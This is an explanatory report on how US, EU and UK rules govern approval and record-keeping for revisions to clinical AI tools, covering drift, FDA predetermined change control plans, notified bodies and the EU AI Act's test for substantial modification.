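# Approving and recording changes to clinical AI: what governance frameworks require of human review and audit trails

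## What counts as a revision to clinical AI, and who has a say in it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help care for patients. Hospitals use it to flag patients who are getting worse, read scans, estimate risks and draft notes. Many of these tools change after installation. A manufacturer (the organisation legally responsible for a medical device, which can be software alone) may retrain a model on newer data, or a hospital may adjust the score at which an alarm sounds. A revision is any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs, including a change to the model, its threshold, its prompt, its inputs or a component it relies on. An update is the act of putting a revision into use. Laws, regulators' guidance and hospital guidance differ on who must approve a revision and what record they must keep. Some revisions also go into clinical use without anyone recognising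 them as revisions.

### One alert, four revisions

A hypothetical hospital has 300 patients on its general wards. Its deterioration alert uses vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, and pages a rapid-response nurse when a score reaches 60. In an average week it pages for 100 patients. Twenty of them need intensive care within a day, and ten other patients deteriorate without triggering a page.

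Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold to 50. The alert now pages for 180 patients and catches 25 of the 30 who deteriorate, but the nurse answers 155 pages for patients who did not need intensive care, up from 80. The model has not changed. Hospitals make this choice with real products. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model whose second version scores each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that each health system picks its own alert threshold after testing the model locally. The score is not a probability, so clinicians cannot tell from the number alone where to set the threshold.

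Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model on two more years of data. The new version performs better on average, but its scores are distributed differently. A patient who would have scored 63 now scores 55, so no page goes out. If the hospital keeps its threshold at 60, the retraining changes which patients trigger a page, much as moving the threshold would.

The laboratory can also change the alert without anyone there knowing that the alert exists. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, where a model with 48 inputs predicted which patients would need hospital care. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood, and the values sent to the model began to shift. Automated monitoring detected this in the middle of the year. The team reran the model with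 and without a correction and found that, after 18 months, risk scores would have shifted by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1% for about 1% of patients. Those errors are small, but a change to a test with more influence on the model's predictions could have produced larger ones.

Last, the supplier may replace the model without changing the screen users see. Epic did something close to this when it replaced its first sepsis model, a regression with fixed coefficients. The second, released in November 2022, is an ensemble of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data and on a specific published definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found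 many false alarms and an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) Because the model's quality depends on where it runs, a supplier's average result gives a particular hospital only a rough idea of how well it will work there.

Generative tools, which produce text in answer to open-ended requests, have more parts that can be revised. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), which summarises a discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in August 2026, lists these as the underlying model, the prompts, document retrieval, the guardrails, the logic that connects the tool's steps, and the user interface. A hospital that edits the standing instructions of a note-drafting tool has made a revision, even if the person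 who made the edit considered it routine.

### Drift, and the choice to leave a model alone

The alert's performance would still change even if a hospital refused every revision it had the power to refuse. Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well an unchanged model performs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, from concept drift, in which that relation changes. An older mix of patients on the wards could cause covariate shift. The COVID-19 pandemic caused concept drift at the University of Michigan Hospital by changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's AI committee switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alarms,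 as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

The laboratory's new test kit is a borderline case. It is a revision because someone decided to change an input, but it also causes drift in a model that nobody changed.

Most drift is less dramatic than Michigan's. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while their models and thresholds stayed the same. One of them closely resembled the invented alert. It predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and made 1.24 million predictions on about 105,000 patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as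 widely as the real ones. Below 1, high scores tend to overstate the danger and low scores to understate it. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but its threshold no longer matched the level of risk the hospital had intended.

The causes of drift are less clear. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, on a tool used by the US Veterans Health Administration, identifies shifts in patient characteristics and in how common the outcome is as the two primary causes. In Kopanitsa's deterioration model, the fall in calibration was associated with missing inputs (a standardised coefficient of −0.42) and late data (−0.35), and hardly at all with patient demographics (−0.05). These associations come from four systems in one organisation, so they do not settle the question, but they suggest that a hospital monitoring only its patient mix could miss drift.

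Leaving a model unchanged is therefore a decision with its own risks, and someone should be responsible for it. The *Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* goes too far in calling retraining a necessary compliance control, because the AI risk framework it cites, from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary.

### Fixed models and models that change during use

The invented alert stays fixed between updates, so someone can test each new version and refuse it before it takes effect. Other models keep adjusting their own parameters or memory as new cases come in, so anyone who wants to approve their revisions has to approve the learning process in advance, with limits on how much it may change the model. Continual adjustment also makes records harder to keep. Noori and colleagues propose saving snapshots of such a model's state, because a version number alone does not identify the state the model was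 in when it scored a given patient.

The line between periodic retraining and continual learning is not sharp. The *Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* points out that when a manufacturer retrains a model every week, adjusting a few parameters each time so that it keeps what it learned earlier, the process works much like continual learning. One response is to reintroduce explicit points for deciding whether to deploy a new version. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing adaptive medical AI, assessed a sepsis model over eleven rounds on a public dataset and made a deployment decision in each. It rejected a new version if its sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) fell below a set minimum. This demonstrated the procedure but did not test it on patients.

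### Who may have to approve

Up to three parties may have to agree to a revision. A regulator must approve only some revisions, and only when the tool is a medical device. In the United States, a manufacturer can get this approval in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future revisions and the tests each must pass. The manufacturer approves revisions to its device under its quality management system, its documented procedures for designing, changing and monitoring its products. The deploying organisation (the hospital or health system) decides what to switch on, usually through an oversight committee that can approve, restrict or stop clinical AI tools.

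In the invented hospital, the manufacturer, and perhaps the regulator, decides on retraining. The hospital controls the threshold if the product lets it. The supplier decides on the replacement model, and the hospital might not get a chance to object. The laboratory approves the test kit, but nobody approves it as a revision to the alert. In voluntary guidance, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals' routine IT procedures flag every institution-wide IT change upstream of a predictive model, and that the committee watch for new measuring devices.

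Several frameworks apply to these decisions. In the United States, these are the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA's quality system regulation, and FDA guidance on PCCPs and decision-support software. The European Union has the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, and the United Kingdom has the Medical Devices Regulations. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group.

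| Framework | Falls on | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Manufacturer | Binding law |
| FDA quality system regulation | Manufacturer | Binding law |
| FDA guidance on PCCPs | Manufacturer | Regulator's recommendation |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Manufacturer or software developer | Regulator's recommendation |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Mainly the manufacturer | Binding law |
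| EU AI Act | Manufacturer (provider) and deploying organisation (deployer) | Binding law, applying in stages |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Manufacturer | Binding law |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Deploying organisation | Voluntary guidance |

None of the US entries puts a binding duty on the hospital. US hospitals still have ordinary duties of care, but these don't include a set procedure for approving a revision.

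### US tools outside device regulation

Device law reaches only devices, and in 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of that category. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for hospital administration, for general wellness, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying test results. It also excludes some decision-support software, which is where most of the difficulty lies. Such software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these statutory tests, which are binding law and concern what the software is for:

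1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
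4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these tests. It is a recommendation and binds neither developers nor the FDA. Under this interpretation, the invented alert is a device. The document's examples include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to alert a professional to deterioration, and software that raises an alarm for sepsis. Both leave the clinician too little time to check the reasoning. Manufacturers have taken products of this kind through FDA review. AgileMD (2024) announced clearance of a deterioration score in June 2024, and MedTech Dive reported on the clearance of a sepsis flag made by the company Bayesian in 2026. However, an earlier MedTech Dive report noted that hospitals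 were already using sepsis tools that the FDA had not reviewed.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance (issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction) replaced a stricter version from 2022. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other tests, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The same policy covers some risk scores, such as one that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

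Cooley, a law firm, says software that gives a single recommendation can be "non-device". The FDA says only that it will not enforce the rules against such software, a policy it could reverse without a new law.

If the law does not count a tool as a medical device, its developer can retrain or replace the model without applying to the FDA and, in practice, without following the device quality rules. The hospital is then the only independent party that might check and approve the revision. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency wants to finalise guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifecycle and to draft advice on generative AI. These plans will probably not change the hospital's position, because guidance about devices does not apply to software that the law excludes.

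A revision can also bring an unregulated tool under regulation. The heart-risk score in the FDA's example becomes a device that the agency intends to oversee if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data of unproven relevance. A product team might see either change as an ordinary improvement, so an oversight committee approving a revision to an unregulated tool has reason to ask whether the tool will remain unregulated.

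### Overseeing outputs and overseeing revisions

Frameworks that call for "human oversight" often mean only that a person can check and overrule the tool's output about a patient. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers people monitoring a system in use. The fourth US test likewise concerns a clinician weighing one recommendation. Neither specifies who should compare a new version with the old one before it goes live.

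Checking the outputs of clinical AI is already hard. FDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or miss what the software did not flag. Cooley objects that the agency supports this warning with a single article from 2004, but Finlayson and colleagues cite mammography software that made radiologists worse at finding disease.

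Some faults appear only across many patients, so even an attentive clinician who sees one patient at a time can miss them. Noori and colleagues logged every prediction an early-warning model made during 212 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could have noticed. The predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory result got older, even in patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours.

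The unit responded to the early alarms by withholding them from physicians during that first hour. This was also a revision, although the model stayed the same. Physicians can judge the alarms that reach them, but someone has to go through the log to find out whether the rule withheld one that mattered.

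## When a revision needs the US regulator's approval

If US law counts a clinical AI tool as a medical device, the manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it and may need permission again to revise it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this arrangement fits AI poorly because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same during use. The agency therefore generally requires another application when the manufacturer needs to change the device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get some later revisions approved in advance. Few manufacturers have used one, so the general rule still applies to most AI devices.

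### The general rule

The threshold for a new application depends on how the device reached the market. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices and requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

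FDA regulations require a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and for a major change in its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval (PMA) is stricter. Unless an exception applies, the manufacturer must file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is small. These regulations legally bind the manufacturer and give the hospital no part in the decision.

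In the hypothetical hospital, retraining lowered one patient's score enough that the system did not page a nurse. A revision that affects whether a nurse comes could clearly affect safety, so the manufacturer would probably need a new 510(k), even if the new version performs better on average.

The manufacturer makes this judgement first. If it concludes that a revision falls below the threshold, it documents the revision under its quality management system and goes ahead. A PMA holder must also include these revisions in its periodic reports to the FDA. The agency may never review a minor revision to a 510(k) device.

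### Approval in advance

The FDA proposed PCCPs for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress added them to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022 as section 515C. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't have to file a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a PCCP the FDA has approved or cleared, provided the device keeps its intended use. In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an official stressed that PCCPs are optional. A manufacturer can still apply separately for each significant revision.

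FDA's guidance recommends to manufacturers how to write a plan. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 edition of the same title, and the two seem to differ little on the plans themselves. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 text cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August edition, describes the same three-part plan, decision sequence and six worked examples as the December edition, on the same page numbers.

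The FDA's quality rules have changed since both editions were published. The December 2024 text cites the old Quality System regulation, but since 2 February 2026 manufacturers have had to follow the Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers. The FDA considers the standard's requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar to the old ones. A manufacturer must still make every revision within its quality management system, whether or not it has a PCCP.

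That system also affects whether a manufacturer can get a plan. The FDA must refuse a PCCP in a PMA application if the manufacturer's methods or facilities do not conform to the quality rules. For a 510(k), it may withhold clearance if the failure to conform is substantially likely to pose a serious risk to health.

### What the plan lists

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The description lists each planned revision, the reason for it and the performance the device should reach afterwards. FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific revisions that the manufacturer can test, so an entry such as "improve the model over time" would be too vague.

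The agency names three kinds of revision that may be suitable. The manufacturer might improve the model's performance by retraining it on new data of the same type from the population the device already serves. It might enable the device to accept inputs from new equipment, or add a limited number of new inputs, such as age. Or it might adapt the device to a subgroup of existing patients after collecting more data on that subgroup.

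By law, every revision in the plan must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general purpose. The FDA also thinks that revisions should generally stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. It allows some exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device. Hypothetical examples in the guidance give a better sense of where the agency draws the line:

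| Device | Revision within the plan | Revision needing a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion analysis for primary care | Use with two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications | Use with a thermographic camera; a version for patients |
| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Assistance with shoulder ultrasound | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
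| Cancer imaging used with a drug | Image processing 20% faster, with equivalent accuracy | A different drug regimen; patients outside the intended population |

A plan does not cover a revision it does not list, even if the revision tests well. The collapsed-lung function was not covered, although it was as sensitive and specific as the feeding-tube function and the manufacturer had trained it on the same database of images. In the ultrasound example, even a labelling update needed a new application because the plan had not listed it. The device's indications already included children, and the manufacturer wanted only to reflect better performance in some of them. If retraining lets an intensive-care monitor predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot add that claim under a plan that does not mention it.

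These limits matter for products whose underlying model may be replaced. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement. A plan that covers only retraining the deterioration alert on newer admissions would not cover switching to a different model.

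### How the manufacturer will make and test each revision

The modification protocol sets out the work behind each listed revision. FDA divides it into four components.

Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect, label, store and use new data. Developers must not learn from the test cases, so the protocol explains how the manufacturer will keep those cases separate. Test cases should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. The protocol also defines the reference standard, the method for establishing each patient's true condition. For an imaging tool, this might be the agreed reading of several specialists.

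In the re-training component, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger re-training, such as a certain quantity of new data, observed drift or a scheduled date. The manufacturer also explains how it will limit overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for other patients.

To evaluate performance, the manufacturer specifies the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It compares the revised device with the original version and the most recent one. It must also check that characteristics the revision was not meant to change still meet their specifications, since retraining a model to raise fewer false alarms could make it miss more patients.

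Update procedures cover how the new version will reach hospitals and what the manufacturer will tell users. They include changes to labelling and training, cybersecurity checks, monitoring after release and any criteria for rollback. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the 2023 draft recommended "real-world monitoring" here, while the final text refers to post-market surveillance plans, which she reads as a move towards more formal monitoring. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to gather information from several sources, look for trends, and use what they find to manage risks and revise the design.

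A plan with several revisions can become hard to follow, so the FDA suggests a traceability table. Its sample has a row for each revision and a column for each component of the protocol, and each cell points to a method described elsewhere in the application. Revisions can share a method. For the invented deterioration alert, a simplified version might look like this:

| Planned revision | Data management | Re-training | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
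|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain once a year | New admissions from several hospitals, with separate test cases | Refit the whole model | Missed patients and false pages, against the original and latest versions | Release to all hospitals, with new performance figures |
| Accept a second make of heart monitor | Paired readings from both makes | None | Agreement between scores from the two makes | Release to all hospitals, with a new compatibility list |
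| Adapt the alert to one hospital | Admissions to that hospital, with separate test cases | Refit only the final step that produces the score | The same measures, on that hospital's test cases | Release to that hospital, with its own performance figures |

An empty cell in the last two columns would mean the manufacturer had promised a revision without saying how it would test or release it.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer then weighs the benefits and risks. For each revision, it compares the revised device with the unrevised one. It considers possible harm and unintended bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. It also has to consider how one revision affects another, and what happens if it makes them all. In the invented alert, a second make of monitor might shift scores slightly, and adapting the model to one hospital might shift them again. Each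 shift could be acceptable alone, but together they could move patients across the paging threshold.

Under a PCCP, the FDA reviews the method for making a revision before anyone has the results. The manufacturer must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but it keeps it in its own files. If the manufacturer later applies for another change, it summarises the revisions already made under the plan, and the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. So a hospital that receives an update under a PCCP should not assume that anyone at the agency has seen the test results for that version.

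Under section 515C, a manufacturer that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its own device with the version that existed before any revisions under the plan. The revised version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### Deciding whether a revision fits

When the manufacturer is ready to make a revision, it checks whether the description of modifications lists it. If so, the manufacturer checks whether it followed the methods and met the specifications in the protocol. If it did both, it documents the revision and the analysis under its quality management system, and can put the revision into use without applying to the FDA.

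If the plan does not list the revision, the general rule applies, so a minor revision may still go ahead without an application. If the plan lists the revision but the protocol was not followed, the manufacturer will probably need to apply, because a PCCP is only for revisions that would generally have needed an application. In either case, FDA recommends going back to the impact assessment to check whether the revision disrupts the plan's risk controls.

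One of the agency's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then programs into the machine. The plan lists retraining for patients with a particular condition, on whom the manufacturer originally had too little data. The aim is to make the recommendations less variable for tidal volume (the air in each breath) and minute volume (the air breathed each minute), with the model optimised for each site.

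The manufacturer does not need a new application if it follows the protocol. It retrains the model, validates the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and meets the acceptance criteria. It then updates the software at the applicable sites and changes the labelling.

Suppose the manufacturer retrains and revalidates the model on new data but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The revision is still on the plan's list, but the FDA concludes that the manufacturer needs a new application because it did not make the revision in the way the plan described.

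The FDA had agreed to a test that used a particular reference standard to define the right answer. Passing against a different standard may not mean the same thing, although nothing in the example suggests that the new one was worse.

A manufacturer that has a better standard must still test against the old one or apply to the regulator again. If it foresees the need, it could make this less likely by writing an acceptable alternative into the protocol.

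### Failed tests and departures from the plan

FDA recommends that the protocol state that if a revision fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not put the revision into use. Choosing not to make a listed revision does not count as a deviation from the plan.

The word "resolve" matters because the manufacturer may test again if it investigates the cause and finds that the failure was unrelated to specific aspects of the PCCP. Baumhardt notes that the final guidance clarified this point. The exception makes sense for a problem such as a corrupted data file, but it leaves the manufacturer to judge its own failure. Repeated attempts on the same test cases also make a pass by chance more likely. The guidance includes a question about how manufacturers will prevent bias when they reuse test data, but it doesn't limit the number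 of attempts.

A manufacturer that releases a significant revision outside its plan, without new authorisation, faces legal consequences. The FDA states that deviations from an authorised PCCP would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". These legal categories can apply to a device because it lacks the required authorisation, even if nobody has tampered with it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits putting such a device into interstate commerce, and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk put the risk slightly lower, writing that deviations "may" have this effect. The FDA encourages manufacturers that consider a deviation insignificant to discuss it with the relevant review team.

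The guidance is only a recommendation, but these prohibitions are binding law, aimed here at the manufacturer. The PCCP guidance does not require a hospital to check that an update followed the plan.

A manufacturer that wants to change its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) will generally need a new application. It can sometimes use a Special 510(k), a route for certain changes to a manufacturer's own device, but it cannot use that route to establish a PCCP. Each device should have only one authorised version of its PCCP at a time. A PCCP is specific to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it, so a manufacturer applying to make a significant revision outside the plan must include a PCCP in that application if it wants one for the revised device.

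### Automatic and site-specific updates

The description of modifications should state whether software will make each revision automatically or whether a person will act on, review or decide on it. Some plans may combine the two. The description should also state how often revisions are expected, which could range from once a year or less to continuously during use.

FDA is willing to consider automatic revisions but acknowledges that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. For the deterioration alert, one boundary might be a limit on how far an automatic adjustment can move any patient's score before a person must review it. The agency recommends that manufacturers use its Q-Submission Program to discuss such plans with staff before applying. These discussions provide feedback but cannot authorise a plan.

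It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a device that changes continuously. Healthcare Dive reported that in November 2024 Jessica Paulsen, a digital health official at the agency, told an advisory committee that it had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. Devices on the market were "locked", or fixed between updates. Later reporting on the uptake of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) does not mention an adaptive device, but it also does not distinguish plans with automatic updates from other plans.

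The manufacturer must also decide whether an update will be global, and so the same for every device in use, or local, and so different between hospitals or even between patients. For a local update, the plan should explain which local conditions justify it. The ventilator software is an example of local updating.

Local updates could reduce the differences in performance between hospitals. But two hospitals with the same product might then run different models, so good results at one would be weaker evidence that the product works well at the other. FDA recommends that the labelling available to users reflect the version they have, including site-specific revisions.

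### What the manufacturer tells users

Section 515C allows the FDA to require labelling that users need to use the device safely and effectively as it changes. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not function as intended under the plan. Any such requirements bind the manufacturer, but most of the detail is in the guidance and is therefore a recommendation.

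FDA recommends that the labelling state from the start that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP. It should also tell users that they may need to install updates, which may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After a revision, the manufacturer should describe what changed and how, summarise current performance, and give relevant information about the supporting data and tests. It can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

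The labelling should not describe planned revisions as though users already had them. If it claims a revision that the manufacturer has not made, the device may be misbranded. If the device must carry a unique device identifier (a code that distinguishes it from other devices), a new version or model needs a new one.

A hospital's oversight committee can test a revision before installation only if it receives notice beforehand. The guidance includes questions for manufacturers to consider about whether users will be able to review the labelling before an update or opt out of the update, but it does not tell manufacturers to offer either. Other questions cover whether users will see the version number alongside the device's outputs, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and report clinically meaningful differences. A hospital that wants these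 things would have to ask for them in its contract.

### How many devices have a plan

In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) used FDA databases to study the uptake of these plans (PCCPs). They identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first of those 43 dates from the third quarter of 2023.

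The researchers also found a list of modifications in public documents for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were reported for 72%. Since the study concerns public reporting, a missing item does not prove that the manufacturer left it out of the plan it gave the FDA. But for about a quarter of these devices, a hospital could not learn from the public record how it would hear about an update.

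Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions for use. A third used notices in the software's interface, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Just over half used at least two methods. A hospital whose supplier relies on revised instructions alone could easily miss an update unless someone there is responsible for reading them.

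Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. They found the process generally accessible to companies with different levels of experience, so unfamiliarity with the FDA may not be the main obstacle. Uptake may have been low partly because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until nearly two of the three years had passed. Some manufacturers may also have no significant revisions planned, or be unable to specify them far enough in advance. The uptake figure is consistent with all of these explanations.

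At least one manufacturer has updated a device under a PCCP. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under the PCCP that the FDA authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the first. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before releasing the new version, they checked that it was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

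For the other 95% or so of recently authorised devices, a supplier that announces a major new version should have either a new FDA authorisation or a documented reason for not needing one, and a hospital can ask which it has. If the supplier says a PCCP covers the revision, the hospital can ask for the FDA's authorisation letter, which cites the plan by title and version number.

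## When a revision needs new approval in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An FDA authorisation has no legal force in Europe, so a manufacturer that also sells there must determine separately whether a revision needs approval. In the European Union (EU), device law already involves an outside assessor in decisions about significant changes. The AI Act adds a separate test, for "substantial modification", which will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Great Britain still uses an older version of the EU's device rules and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Lawmakers in Brussels and London are reconsidering how they treat revisions, and neither system yet has a working counterpart to the US predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

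### The notified body's part

Before selling a device in the EU, a manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that it hires and that a national authority has designated to assess devices. No EU agency clears devices as the FDA does. For most devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, the manufacturer can instead declare that the device complies. But Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* explains that most medical AI is in Class IIa or above, where a notified body must carry out the assessment.

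The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets legally binding rules on revisions for manufacturers. Under the assessment route in its Annex IX, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of any plan for substantial changes to its quality management system or the range of devices that system covers. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body certifies each device's technical file, so it must also approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. It decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment (the full check against the Regulation) or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

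Much diagnostic AI is in Class IIa or IIb, where the notified body examines a sample of technical files. The Regulation does not define what retraining counts as significant for these devices. Annex VII requires notified bodies to have procedures and contract terms for assessing changes, including a way to judge their significance, so the working criteria are usually in the manufacturer's agreement with its notified body. Notified bodies could therefore treat similar revisions differently. The hospital is not a party to the agreement and has no formal role in the decision.

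### Devices with old certificates

Some devices still have certificates under the directives that the MDR replaced. Manufacturers may keep selling them until 2027 or 2028 if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), also known as MDCG 2020-3, covers only how to apply that condition. It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states. The guidance is not binding and includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the European Commission's official position.

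OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3*, an explanation for manufacturers, describes a main flowchart and four subsidiary ones, including one for software. If a change is significant, the manufacturer must get full certification under the MDR, not just a supplement to the old certificate, before it can sell the revised device. That gives a manufacturer a strong reason to delay retraining a drifting model until the new certificate arrives, even if retraining sooner would help patients.

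Manufacturers whose devices already have MDR certificates fall outside this guidance. They have to go by the MDR's annexes and their notified body's procedures.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act is also binding law. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which for a medical device is normally the manufacturer. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it.

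Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. Those requirements include rules on training data, accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and automatic logs.

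Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment if a modification is substantial, even if the provider has stopped distributing the system and only its current users will have the modified version.

Under Article 25, a hospital or other deploying organisation that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties, provided the system remains high-risk. A hospital that retrained a purchased model on its own scans would have to consider whether it had made such a modification. Choosing a threshold from a range that the manufacturer had tested and documented would be much less likely to qualify, because the manufacturer had planned for that change.

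The coordination group and the AI Act's board of member states issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on the overlap between the two laws. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced it on 19 June 2025. The guidance recommends an approach and creates no new duties. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not go through a separate procedure for each law. Revisions still need a separate test under each law. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains that a "substantial modification" under the AI Act does not automatically match a significant change under device law.

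The tests could produce different results for the same change. A planned retraining that makes a model more sensitive might need the notified body's approval as a change to the device without being a substantial modification under the AI Act. An unplanned software change that stopped the tool from logging some events might put it in breach of the AI Act without affecting its diagnostic performance.

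### Changes fixed at the first assessment

Article 43(4) of the Act exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, that documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

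Most clinical AI does not learn continually, so the wording of this exemption does not fit a model that the manufacturer retrains once a year and then freezes. The manufacturer would instead rely on Article 3(23), whose definition excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. The result should be the same, provided the manufacturer described the retraining precisely enough for the notified body to assess it.

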